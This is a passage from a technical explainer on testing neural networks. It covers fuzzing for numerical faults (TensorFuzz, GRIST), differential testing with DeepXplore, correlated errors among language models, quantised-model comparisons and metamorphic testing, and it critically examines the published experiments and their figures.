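To test whether the method finds such faults, Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier on MNIST with a cross-entropy loss that they deliberately wrote in an unsafe way. After 35,000 training steps of 100 images each, the classifier labeled 98% of the validation images correctly. No image in MNIST caused a numerical error.

TensorFuzz started from randomly chosen MNIST images and found a non-finite value (infinity or "not a number") in all ten runs. Random search found none in ten trials of 100,000 samples each. If those million samples were independent, probably fewer than three in a million inputs drawn this way produce a non-finite value.

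The comparison shows that the whole loop works much better than random search on this network, but not how much of the advantage comes from the novelty rule. A fuzzer that keeps altered images and alters them again can move far from its seeds, even if it chooses which images to keep at random. Odena and Goodfellow do not say whether their random search accumulated changes in this way. They also planted the fault themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such faults are.

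This fault would not affect the labels a finished network assigns, because a classifier does not need its loss function to label an image. During training, however, a loss that is "not a number" leads to weight updates that are also "not a number", and one such update can ruin the network.

The usual repair is to avoid computing the small probability at all. TorchLean's *BugZoo*, a set of typical bugs with safer alternatives, contrasts the unsafe sequence of softmax and logarithm with a function that computes the logarithm directly from the scores:

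log pᵢ = zᵢ − m − log(sum over j of exp(zⱼ − m)),

where zᵢ is the score of class i and m is the highest score. With two scores of 108 and 0, the lower class gets a log-probability of −108, which is finite. TorchLean includes a machine-checked proof that its standard loss has this form, but the proof does not cover losses that users write themselves.

Programmers often add a small constant instead, so that the logarithm never receives zero. *Exposing Numerical Bugs in Deep Learning via Gradient Back-Propagation* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a program in which this failed. The program computed log(10⁻¹⁰ + 1 − x) for a value x that should never exceed 1. Rounding made x larger than 1 by between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, at least a hundred times the added constant. The logarithm therefore received a negative number and returned "not a number".

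In another program, the author added a constant to √σ to avoid dividing by zero. This made the division safe, but training also needs the derivative of the square root, 1/(2√σ), which is undefined at σ = 0. The program ran for some time before it produced "not a number".

### Searching with gradients

A gradient measures how a small change to each input value would change a chosen output. Following it is often much faster than altering inputs at random. Odena and Goodfellow doubted that gradients would help find numerical errors, because there is no straightforward way to measure how close an ordinary number is to "not a number".

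Yan and colleagues measure how close an operation's input is to an invalid value. For example, log(x) is invalid at x = 0, and the distance from x to 0 is an ordinary number with a gradient. Their tool, GRIST, first scans a program for risky operations such as unguarded logarithms. It then builds a separate loss function for each one and uses gradients to change the training data or random starting values until the operation fails.

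GRIST found 78 numerical bugs in 63 real programs, with a limit of 30 minutes. Fifty-six were previously unknown, and at the time of the paper developers had confirmed eight and fixed three. GRIST triggered 76 of the bugs in all ten repeated runs, while running the programs on their own data triggered only 37 in all ten. GRIST missed one known bug and raised no false alarms. On the same programs, DEBAR, which analyses the code without running it, missed 31 bugs and raised 12 false alarms.

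These results answer the doubt about gradients for operations whose invalid inputs are known. They do not show that GRIST is better than TensorFuzz, since the baselines were DEBAR and the programs' own data. GRIST also needs a list of risky operations and a gradient that reaches them, while TensorFuzz can work with any objective function that returns true or false, including one that searches text for a word.

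### Faults in published code

In the 2019 version of TensorFuzz, Odena and his co-authors report finding broken loss functions in popular GitHub repositories. This is better evidence of practical value than the digit classifier, because nobody had planted the faults. Two years later, Yan and colleagues found 56 previously unknown bugs, which suggests that numerical faults were fairly common in public code.

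The co-authors also used the system while improving TensorFlow's performance. A programmer who rewrites a function to run faster usually wants it to return the same results as before. A fuzzer can check this property by differential testing, with the old version as the oracle.

Exact equality is too strict for many such changes because the result of computer arithmetic can depend on the order of operations. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The tester has to allow a small difference, and allowing a larger one reduces false alarms but misses more faults. Odena and Goodfellow had less of this problem when they tested a classifier against its quantised copy, because they compared labels.

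In the notes accompanying the code, Odena and Goodfellow call TensorFuzz a prototype and say they hope people will eventually use it to test real software. Google does not officially support it, and according to a 2026 paper on fuzzing, nobody has maintained it since 2019.

### Unwanted words from a language model

Odena and Goodfellow tested a small language model they had trained on Shakespeare for repeated and forbidden words. The model was an LSTM, a type of network that reads text in order and carries an internal state from one character to the next. Given an opening string, it continued the text by choosing each next character at random according to the probabilities it assigned.

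The fuzzer altered the opening string and recorded the model's internal state at the end of that string. It reset the random number generator to the same seed before each continuation, so the same string always produced the same continuation and every finding was repeatable. However, each finding applies only to one string and one sequence of random choices, and another sequence might continue the string harmlessly.

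TensorFuzz and random search each ran for 24 hours, and both produced continuations that repeated a word too often. TensorFuzz also produced six of the ten forbidden words, while random search produced one. This fits the idea that guidance matters most when violations are rare, since random search will find common violations without it.

The evidence is thin because Odena and Goodfellow ran each method only once, so chance could account for part of the difference. Some of the forbidden words may also be easy to produce. A character-level model tends to complete unfinished words, so a string that ends with the first few letters of a forbidden word makes that word more likely. Odena and Goodfellow do not report which strings produced the six words.

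### Wrong answers that satisfy the property

A non-finite loss is wrong whatever the image shows, so the check needs no labels. It can still raise false alarms if the tester applies it to every intermediate value, because some programs deliberately set a score to minus infinity so that the softmax gives an option a probability of zero. Checking only the final output avoids these false alarms.

Missed faults are the larger problem. The digit classifier mislabelled about 2% of the validation images, but the check caught none of these mistakes because no MNIST image caused a numerical error. When a network labels a 4 as a 9, its scores are usually ordinary numbers and the program runs normally.

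To catch wrong labels, the tester has to state a property that involves the label. A common choice is that a classifier should give the same label to every image within a small distance of a seed image. This covers many more faults than a check for non-finite values, but it assumes that all of those images have the same correct label.

### A batch fuzzer from 2026

Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, use a property of this kind and change the loop so that it tests many seeds at once. Each seed comes with a specification in two parts. The first gives a lower and an upper limit for every pixel, which together form a box around the seed. The second requires the network to keep its label c\* everywhere in the box:

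min over c ≠ c\* of (f(x) for class c\* − f(x) for class c) > 0,

where f(x) is the list of scores. If the correct class scores 5.1 and the next highest 4.9, the margin is 0.2 and the property holds. If an altered image lowers the scores to 4.8 and 4.9, the margin is −0.1 and the image is a violation.

In the formal definition, c\* is the label that the network gives to the seed, but in the experiments the program compares the output with the true label. The two labels are the same if the network classifies the seed correctly. If it does not, the seed itself already counts as a violation in the experiments.

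TensorFuzz also runs the network on batches, but it checks coverage one input at a time. Zhang and Sui carry out every step on the whole batch. They add a layer before the network to move any out-of-range pixel back within its limits, and a layer after the network to check the property. A single pass then checks every specification in the batch, if they all concern the same network.

The limits also determine the size of the alterations. Suppose one pixel may vary over a range of 0.4 and another over a range of 0.02, and the scale factor is 0.1. Separate step sizes would be 0.04 and 0.002. A common step size based on the average range would be 0.021, which is slightly more than the second pixel's whole range but only about a twentieth of the first's. The scale factor grows each time the fuzzer chooses the same seed, rising from 0.1 to 0.19 at the second choice and about 0.65 at the tenth.

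About half of the alterations follow the gradient in the direction that increases the network's error, which is a standard way to construct adversarial examples. Another 30% add random noise, and 20% push pixel values towards their limits. TensorFuzz, by contrast, uses only random changes.

The rule for choosing which inputs to alter is also different. An input gets 10 points if it activates a neuron for the first time and 100 if it violates the property, and its chance of selection is proportional to its points. Among three inputs with 10, 100 and 110 points, the chances are 4.5%, 45.5% and 50%. TensorFuzz keeps an input only if its state is new. Zhang and Sui also keep every input that violates the property, even if its state is not new, and are much more likely to choose it for further alteration.

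They compared the batch fuzzer with a version of their own program that handles one input at a time and uses a fixed step size. The tests covered traffic signs, CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). These are the results with separate step sizes for each pixel:

| | Traffic signs | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, one at a time | 19,229 | 14,562 | 16,890 |
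| Violations, batch | 75,208 | 61,527 | 25,274 |
| Inputs per second, one at a time | 79.6 | 15.2 | 10.9 |
| Inputs per second, batch | 417.9 | 524.0 | 430.7 |
| Neuron coverage, one at a time | 100% | 57.19% | 59.04% |
| Neuron coverage, batch | 100% | 64.07% | 70.04% |

The batch fuzzer found about four times as many violations as the slower version on traffic signs and CIFAR-100, and 1.5 times as many on TinyImageNet. It processed all 199 TinyImageNet specifications in one minute, while the slower version had 60 seconds for each, or 199 minutes in total.

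Most of the gain comes from speed. A common step size gave nearly the same results as separate ones on traffic signs and CIFAR-100, and it found 23,125 violations on TinyImageNet. Zhang and Sui found no significant difference between the two approaches in five repeated runs at the default scale factor. But when the scale factor was very small, separate step sizes found 27% more violations on TinyImageNet at 0.01 and 38% more at 0.05.

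Neuron coverage cannot explain the gain on traffic signs, where both fuzzers reached 100%. Once every neuron has been active, coverage adds nothing to an input's score, and only violations guide the search. Zhang and Sui acknowledge that neuron coverage is a coarse measure and does not necessarily rise with the number of violations. They did not test a version without coverage feedback, so the contribution of that feedback is unknown.

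The violation counts measure inputs, and there may be far fewer distinct faults. The traffic-sign test had at most 45 specifications, so its 75,208 violations average at least 1,671 per specification. The program discards exact copies, but it counts two images separately even if they differ only slightly in one pixel. On TinyImageNet, the fuzzer generated 430.7 inputs per second, or about 25,800 in a minute, and 25,274 of them were violations. If the rate was steady, about 98% of the images it generated broke the property.

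Such a high share makes sense for a fuzzer that mostly alters images that already violate the property. It also means the count mainly measures how fast the program produces images. The number of specifications with at least one violation would be more informative about the networks, but Zhang and Sui do not report it.

Some of the figures for the slower version are also hard to interpret. In each of the three tests, it took between 60.12 and 60.18 seconds to find its first violation, almost exactly the time limit for one specification. Zhang and Sui attribute this to its low speed. Another possible explanation is that the program recorded violations only when it finished a specification, since three such different tests would otherwise be unlikely to give nearly the same time.

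The traffic-sign results are also inconsistent. In the main results, the slower version found 19,229 violations in total. In a separate comparison, the batch fuzzer was 34,586 violations ahead after an hour. If the batch total was still 75,208, the slower version would have found about 40,600, and the batch fuzzer would have found about 1.9 times as many violations instead of four times as many.

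Zhang and Sui did not run TensorFuzz for comparison, because its code is out of date and does not accept their specifications. All their tests involve image classifiers. They leave transformers, the type of network behind current language models, for future work and note that these would need different inputs and different measures of coverage.

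## Disagreement between two models

Differential testing runs two systems on the same input and flags any difference between their outputs. It can compare two separately trained neural networks, or a network and its quantised copy, which stores the same numbers with fewer bits. The meaning of a flagged difference depends on which kind of pair is being compared.

If two separately trained classifiers label an image 4 and 9, at least one is wrong, but the comparison does not show which, and both are wrong if the digit is a 7. If there are only two possible answers, such as "malicious" and "harmless", and the classifiers disagree, exactly one is wrong. When several answers are acceptable, a difference does not prove that either network is wrong. Two driving networks that steer by 3.0 and 3.2 degrees may both keep the car in its lane, so the tester has to decide how large a difference matters.

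When a quantised copy is compared with the original model, the original serves as the reference. The developers want the copy to behave like the original, so a difference shows that quantisation has changed something, though not necessarily for the worse. If the original labels a 4 as a 9 and the copy labels it as a 4, the comparison flags the copy's correct answer.

### How DeepXplore searches for disagreements

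Good classifiers agree on most ordinary images, so DeepXplore uses gradients to alter an image until they disagree. It starts with a seed to which all the networks give the same label, c. It then picks one network, j, at random and tries to lower that network's probability for c while keeping the other networks' probabilities for c high. If Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to label c for image x, the search maximises

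obj₁(x) = (sum over all k ≠ j of Fₖ(x)[c]) − λ₁ × Fⱼ(x)[c].

The number λ₁ sets how much weight the search puts on changing network j's label. Suppose networks A, B and C give a seed image the label 4 with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the program picks C as network j, and λ₁ is 1. The objective is then 0.95 + 0.90 − 0.92 = 0.93. After some changes to the image, the probabilities might be 0.93, 0.87 and 0.41, which raises the objective to 1.39. If C now gives 9 a probability of 0.52, it labels the image 9 while A and B still label it 4, so the program stores the image.

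To reach new internal states as well, the program adds the activation fₙ(x) of a randomly chosen neuron n that no stored test has activated:

obj(x) = obj₁(x) + λ₂ × fₙ(x).

A larger λ₂ puts more weight on coverage and less on disagreement. At each step, the program computes the gradient of this sum with respect to every input value and moves the input a short way in that direction:

x ← x + s × ∂obj/∂x,

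where s is the step size. The coverage term has a weakness when n is a single ReLU neuron. If the neuron's weighted sum is well below zero, a small change to the image leaves its activation at zero, so its gradient is zero too. The term can strengthen a neuron that is already slightly active, but it cannot switch on one that is fully off.

The program checks that the networks agree on a seed, but not that their answer is correct. If they all misclassify a seed in the same way, pushing network j away from the shared answer may lead it to the correct one, and the program would still record this as a difference. This should be rare for the digit classifiers, which were between 98.33% and 98.96% accurate.

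### Limits on how the input may change

Following the raw gradient could turn a photograph into an image no camera would produce, so Pei and colleagues modify the gradient before each step. To imitate a change in lighting, the program averages the gradient over all pixels and brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount. If four pixels have gradients of 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0, the average is 0.1, so the program brightens all four, including the second, whose own gradient is negative.

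Two other rules imitate an obstructed lens. One confines all changes to a single rectangle, which the program can place anywhere in the image. The other allows the program only to darken several tiny patches, like specks of dirt.

The program may change an Android app only by adding entries to its manifest, the file that declares the app's components and permissions. The code and existing entries stay the same, so the app keeps its functions and a malicious app stays malicious. Disagreements are easier to interpret for Android apps than for images, because a network that labels an altered malicious app harmless must be wrong. In one example, the program added several entries, including a Bluetooth feature, to a malicious app, and a classifier then marked the app as harmless.

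### What DeepXplore found in 2017

Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five datasets, using 2,000 randomly chosen seeds per run. On average, the program took about a second on a laptop to find an input on which the networks disagreed.

| Dataset | Task | Differences found per network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognising digits | 827 to 1,968 |
| ImageNet | Naming objects in photographs | 1,969 to 1,996 |
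| Udacity driving images | Choosing a steering angle | 1,720 to 1,930 |
| PDF files | Detecting malicious files | 789 to 1,253 |
| Android apps | Detecting malicious apps | 2,000 |

In one driving example, a network correctly output a left turn for an image of a bend, but a right turn, towards the guardrail, for a slightly darker version of the image. The counts show that fairly simple changes to most seeds could produce a disagreement. They do not estimate how often such networks disagree in normal use, because the program keeps altering each seed until the networks disagree.

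To measure the effect of the coverage term, Pei and colleagues ran the search on MNIST three times without it (λ₂ = 0) and three times with it (λ₂ = 1). They measured diversity as the average distance between a generated image and its seed, summed over all pixels.

| Run | Distance from seed, without and with | Neuron coverage, without and with | Differences found, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
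| 1 | 237.9 and 283.3 | 69.4% and 70.6% | 871 and 776 |
| 2 | 194.6 and 253.2 | 66.7% and 67.8% | 789 and 680 |
| 3 | 170.8 and 182.7 | 68.9% and 70.2% | 734 and 658 |

The term raised coverage by little more than one percentage point, increased the distance by 7% to 30% and reduced the number of differences by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues accept fewer differences in return for more varied ones. However, this experiment allowed only changes in lighting, so images made from the same seed could differ only in overall brightness. A greater distance therefore means that the program made the digit brighter or darker, and does not show that the term led to more kinds of failure.

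They also labelled 100 of the generated images by a majority vote of the three networks, added them to the 60,000 MNIST training images and retrained the networks for five rounds. On average, accuracy rose by one to three percentage points more than with 100 randomly selected images or 100 adversarial examples. A three-point lead is surprising for networks like these, because a network with 98.33% accuracy can gain at most 1.67 points. Either the networks started lower, they lost accuracy with the other images, or accuracy was measured on harder data.

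The majority vote is also not fully independent of the search. The search keeps two networks predicting the seed's label while it changes the third's prediction, so the vote normally returns that label. The training labels are therefore correct only if the networks classified the seed correctly and the alteration left the digit recognisable.

In a further experiment, the tester knew in advance which network to trust. Pei and colleagues trained one digit classifier on the normal data and another on a copy in which 30% of the 9s were mislabelled as 1. They generated images that the first network labelled 9 and the second labelled 1, then searched for the most similar training images, which identified 95.6% of the mislabelled ones. The method requires a network already trained on clean data, and a tester would also want to know how many correctly labelled images it flags.

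### Errors that both models make

Differential testing misses an error if both models make it. Suppose a tester runs models A and B on 1,000 inputs to find A's errors. Each model gets 50 wrong. They give the same wrong answer on 30 inputs, and their other errors fall on different inputs. Comparing their answers therefore exposes 20 of A's errors and misses 30.

| Model A | Model B | Inputs | Result of the comparison |
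|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 930 | Passes, correctly |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Flagged, correctly |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | False alarm |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 30 | Missed fault |

The comparison raises 40 alarms, half of them on inputs where only B is wrong, and misses 30 of A's 50 errors. Suppose A makes a errors and B makes b errors. If they make the same error on s inputs and different errors on d inputs, the number of alarms is a + b − 2s − d. Here that is 50 + 50 − 60 − 0 = 40.

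If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on an average of 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5 inputs. If the nine wrong digits were equally likely, the models would choose the same one on about 0.3 inputs. The comparison would raise about 97 alarms and miss almost none of A's errors.

A more accurate second model does not necessarily catch more faults. If B made only 35 errors but still shared 30 of them with A, false alarms would fall from 20 to 5, but missed faults would stay at 30. Catching A's errors depends more on B failing on different inputs than on B's overall accuracy.

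Pei and colleagues acknowledge that DeepXplore cannot find a mistake that all the tested networks make. They do not consider this a significant problem in practice, because developers mostly build and train networks independently, so the networks are unlikely to all make the same mistake. The 1986 experiment on separately written programs had already cast doubt on similar reasoning for ordinary software. Researchers have since measured shared errors directly in language models.

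### Shared errors among language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford University's HELM. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both answered incorrectly.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
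|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance would predict. Models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. Accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. According to the study's regression for HELM, two models from different companies would choose the same wrong option about 74% of the time if both were one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and about 52% of the time if both were one standard deviation below. As models improve, each will make fewer errors, but if this pattern continues, comparison with another good model will catch a smaller share of them.

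Models from different companies do not always make independent errors. On HELM, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A tester who used one to check the other would have missed errors on more than a fifth of the questions.

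The study also covers the common practice of using one language model to judge another's answers. This is differential testing when the judge's own answers replace the answer key. The judge accepts a wrong answer if it made the same mistake, and rejects a right answer if its own answer is wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones.

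Agreement on wrong answers matters to a tester only in proportion to how often both models are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for both by dividing the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. In the example with models A and B, this is 30/(20 + 20 + 30), or about 43%, which is the share of failures that the comparison misses. The baseline for chance assumes that the models err independently. It takes the expected share of cases with at least one error in which both models are wrong, and multiplies it by the rate at which other models, when wrong, choose the same answer. If each model is wrong 5% of the time, the expected share is 0.0025/0.0975, or about 2.6%, so even a rate of 60% gives a baseline of only about 1.5%.

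Adding more models helps expose errors but does not necessarily resolve them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

By these figures, comparing all fifteen models would catch most of the best model's mistakes. The best model was wrong on 9.5% of the questions, and all fifteen were wrong together on only 1.6%. So on at least 7.9% of the questions the best model was wrong and another model was right, which means that at least 83% of its errors came with a disagreement. But the comparison would also flag a question whenever the weakest model was wrong, and a vote on the flagged questions would often favour the wrong answer, so somebody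 would still have to look up the law.

High confidence does not rule out a shared mistake either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models tested were wrong on six of them, and GPT-4.1 and the Claude models tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample is small, and at least one comparison was not statistically significant. Some apparent shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, in which case the models' shared answer is correct.

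### Near ties between a model and its quantised copy

A model and its copy are far more alike than two separately trained models. Pei and colleagues tried DeepXplore on pairs of increasingly similar digit classifiers. When the training sets differed by 10,000 of 60,000 images, DeepXplore needed 257 steps on average to find a disagreement. With a difference of 100 images it needed 616 steps, and with a difference of one image it found no disagreement in 1,000 steps.

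If rounding changes no output score by more than ε, a model and its quantised copy can assign different labels to an input only when the model's top two scores differ by at most 2ε. The highest score can fall by at most ε and the second highest can rise by at most ε, so a larger gap cannot close. With ε = 0.01, the label cannot change for an image with top scores of 5.1 and 4.9, but it can for one with 5.01 and 5.00. Searching for disagreements therefore means looking for inputs whose top two scores are nearly equal.

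Near ties of this kind can be very rare in ordinary data. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with 32-bit numbers, then made a second version by truncating all its weights and activations to 16 bits. The two versions gave the same label to all 10,000 MNIST test images. TensorFuzz used the 32-bit network's activations to guide its search for disagreements and changed no pixel by more than 0.4. It found disagreements close to about 70% of the images it started from. Random search found none with the same number of alterations.

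The evidence that coverage feedback helped is better here than in the search for numerical errors, because nobody had planted a fault. But the experiment was small. The published plot shows ten runs, and if each started from one image, 70% means seven images out of ten, which is consistent with a true rate between about 35% and 93%.

Odena and Goodfellow chose the limit of 0.4 because they considered nearly all images within it to have a clear class. If pixels range from 0 for black to 1 for white, this limit allows large changes. MNIST digits are white on black, so a stroke could darken from 1 to 0.6 while the background brightened from 0 to 0.4, reducing the contrast from 1 to 0.2. With a limit of 0.5, the digit could become indistinguishable from the background. Random noise is unlikely to push every pixel in the worst direction, so most of the altered digits are probably still readable.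 Small details are easier to lose, such as the gap at the top of a 4, which may be only a few pixels wide. If those pixels brighten while the strokes beside them darken, the digit becomes hard to tell from a 9.

A disagreement on an unreadable image shows that quantisation changed the network's answer, but it doesn't show an error, because the image has no correct label. Somebody would have to look at the images to support the claim that the disagreements were real errors that could have occurred in use.

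### Larger quantisation tests on image classifiers

*DeepEvolution* (2019) repeated the comparison of 32-bit and 16-bit digit classifiers, with TensorFuzz as the baseline. In the two tests, TensorFuzz found 8 and 17 inputs on which the classifiers differed. Most of the other search methods, which try to maximise coverage directly, found more.

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, covered seven image classifiers, including two for ImageNet. Their fuzzer generated tests on each original network for 24 hours under each of six coverage criteria. They then ran these tests on copies in which they had truncated 1%, 50% or 100% of the weights from 32 to 16 bits. The seeds had revealed no errors caused by truncation. These are the numbers of such errors that the tests revealed when multisection coverage guided the fuzzer:

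| Network | 1% of weights | 50% of weights | 100% of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 17 | 79 | 77 |
| LeNet-5 | 7 | 46 | 49 |
| VGG-16 | 5 | 48 | 44 |
| MobileNet | 46 | 783 | 819 |
| ResNet-50 | 11 | 41,217 | 41,132 |

Truncating half the weights revealed many more errors than truncating 1%, but truncating the rest made little difference. In 18 of the 42 combinations of network and criterion, the fully truncated copy produced fewer errors than the half-truncated ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that rounding errors sometimes cancel each other out. The smaller gaps could also be due to chance, since each 50% figure averages five random selections of weights, while there is only one way to truncate them all.

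The number of failing inputs for ResNet-50 rose more than three-thousandfold between 1% and 50%, far more than for the other networks. The increase for MobileNet was about seventeenfold. Many small rounding errors could hardly explain such a jump in only one network, so it may come from a particular fault in the conversion. A developer would want to investigate this before using the copy, although the number of failing inputs is not enough to identify the fault.

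### Quantised language models

Developers often quantise language models, storing each weight in eight bits or fewer. At that precision, answers change often enough for the differences to appear on ordinary test questions, without a search for inputs that reveal them. Comparing overall accuracy can still miss these changes. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 75% of questions correctly both before and after quantisation. Its answers may have changed from right to wrong on 15% of all questions and from wrong to right on another 15%.

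Correctness agreement is the share of questions that both versions of a model answer correctly. If both have accuracy α, this share can lie anywhere between max(0, 2α − 1) and α. At an accuracy of 60%, it can be as low as 20%, in which case 40% of the questions have gone from right to wrong and another 40% from wrong to right. Rababah and colleagues tested four models at precisions from eight bits down to two and found that individual answers usually changed even when accuracy held steady. Differential testing detects these changes without an answer key, and it also detects changes from one wrong answer to another, which correctness agreement does not measure.

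*Chinese Decision* (2026) reports a large comparison of this kind. Three models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters each made 307,900 decisions with 16-bit weights and again with 8-bit weights. The two versions of each model gave the same answer 98.92% to 99.19% of the time, so roughly 2,500 to 3,300 answers per model changed. For each model, between 948 and 1,240 answers went from right to wrong, and a number in the same range went from wrong to right. These changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy changed by at most 0.018 percentage points. Agreement was lowest, at about 97%, on questions that asked for a score. Neighbouring scores often have similar probabilities, so this result is consistent with most changes coming from near ties.

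Some differences come from the software rather than from quantisation. In a separate check of 1,200 decisions with the largest model, switching software at the same precision changed 0.83% of the answers, or about ten, as many as switching precision on the same software. A tester who changes both at once cannot tell which caused a difference, so the original should run on the same software as the copy.

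For longer texts, exact equality is too strict a check. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) tested a quantized copy of a model with an average of 5.7 bits per weight. At each position in a text by the original model, the copy chose the next token (a word or part of a word), and its choice differed from the original's at 124 of 6,531 positions, or 1.9%. If such differences occurred independently, about 85% of texts of 100 tokens would contain at least one. Many of these differences may be harmless, so a tester has to compare something more specific than the wording, such as the final answer to a calculation.

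*Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) presents PrecisionDiff, a tool that automatically generates inputs on which a language model behaves differently at different numerical precisions.

### Whether a changed answer signals an error

If quantisation mainly changes answers that the model was unsure of, a change might be a warning that the original answer is wrong. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) tested this idea on 8,398 multiple-choice questions with two small Qwen3 models. An 8-bit copy of the smaller model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, changed 5.0% of the 16-bit original's answers, while accuracy went from 49.6% to 49.5%. A 6-bit copy was 49.8% accurate but differed from the 8-bit copy on 15.8% of the questions. With four bits, 50.6% of the answers differed and accuracy fell to 36.8%.

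Khan and T tested how well disagreement between the 8-bit copy and a lower-precision copy predicted which of the 8-bit copy's answers were wrong. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best disagreement score reached 0.684 for the smaller model.

A simpler warning score did equally well. The entropy of an answer measures how evenly the model divides its probability among the options:

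H = −(sum over all options i of pᵢ × log pᵢ).

Probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of about 0.17, while 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10 give 1.25. Entropy requires no second copy of the model, and its AUROC of 0.682 differed from that of disagreement between two copies by only about 0.001, well within the margin of error. The larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gave a similar result. The scores are probably close because a slight change to the weights mostly alters answers whose probabilities were already close together, and many of those can be identified from entropy alone.

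Adding random noise to the weights, in the same amount as 4-bit rounding, gave a signal about as informative as the rounding did, so the signal does not seem to depend on anything particular to quantisation. With a 3-bit copy, a disagreement score based on the distance between the two models' probabilities fell to 0.410, which is worse than guessing. The 3-bit copy answered almost at random, so its probabilities differed most from the original model's on questions the original answered confidently, and those answers were more often right.

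These results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, with simulated quantisation. They suggest that a lower-precision copy does little to help a tester find the model's own mistakes, though the comparison can still be useful for its original purpose of finding what quantisation has changed. Running the 8-bit copy again with the answer options reordered worked better, with an AUROC of 0.732, although the extra run had to read about a third more data than a run of the 6-bit copy.

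## Different answers to inputs that should be treated alike

Changing the order of the options in a multiple-choice question should not change which answer a model chooses. Khan and T could therefore look for unreliable answers with a single copy of a model, by rerunning it on reordered options. This is a form of metamorphic testing.

### One model and no new labels

A metamorphic relation is a stated link between the outputs that related inputs should receive. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

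Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2.

Here f is the system under test, Rᵢ is a relation between its inputs and Rₒ is a relation between its outputs. If the inputs satisfy Rᵢ but the outputs do not satisfy Rₒ, the test reports a violation. Usually the tester transforms an existing input, the source input, into a follow-up input so that the two satisfy Rᵢ.

The method dates from 1998 and was meant for ordinary programs. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program p that adds two numbers and should satisfy p(a, b) = p(a, 0) + p(b, 0). If the program subtracts instead, p(5, 3) is 2, while p(5, 0) + p(3, 0) is 8. The test exposes the bug without needing the correct value of 5 + 3. A program that returns twice the sum is also wrong but passes, because both sides are 16.

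Cho and colleagues found a violation of this kind in a 2023 version of GPT-4. The task was to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-4 answered "neutral" for one pair of sentences and "entailment" for a paraphrase of it. The first answer was correct, because the premise did not show that the man it described was performing for anyone. But a tester can see that the two answers conflict without knowing which is right. Once someone has written the relation, in this case that paraphrases should get the same answer, it applies to any number of unlabelled texts.

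### Equality, tolerance and change

For a classifier, the relation usually requires the output to stay the same. For example, an image should get the same class before and after a slight blur. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives a text example, in which replacing a word with a synonym should not change a sentence's sentiment.

Equality is too strict for a steering angle, so the tester sets a tolerance δ and requires |θ(x) − θ(x′)| ≤ δ. With a tolerance of 2 degrees, outputs of 3.0 and 4.5 degrees pass, while 3.0 and 6.0 are a violation. Free text also needs a tolerance. Cho and colleagues used a small language model to score how similar two answers were, and treated them as equivalent if the score was above 0.8. They chose their limits to keep 75% of the true faults in preliminary data, giving up the other quarter to reduce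 false alarms.

Other relations require the output to change. Replacing an adjective with its opposite should change a sentence's sentiment, and writing the nouns and adjectives in capitals should make the sentiment stronger.

None of these relations shows that an answer is correct. A digit classifier that labels a 4 as a 9 both before and after a blur satisfies the equality relation, and so does one that labels every image 9. A relation that requires the label to change would expose the classifier that always answers 9, but not necessarily the other one.

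Cho and colleagues could measure how often this happens because their datasets already had labels. Averaged over 36 relations, the relation held in about 26% of tests even though the model's answer to the source input did not match the label. This figure probably overstates consistent mistakes. In one of the four tasks, the model had to name the relationship between two entities in a text. Where the dataset listed several correct relationships, the researchers picked one at random as the label, so a correct answer could be counted as wrong. In another 11% of tests, the answer to the source input matched its label but the relation failed. Testing with labels alone would have missed these violations because the follow-up input has no label.

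### DeepTest

Between 2017 and 2019, three systems combined metamorphic relations with feedback from activations. They tested image networks that are now several generations old.

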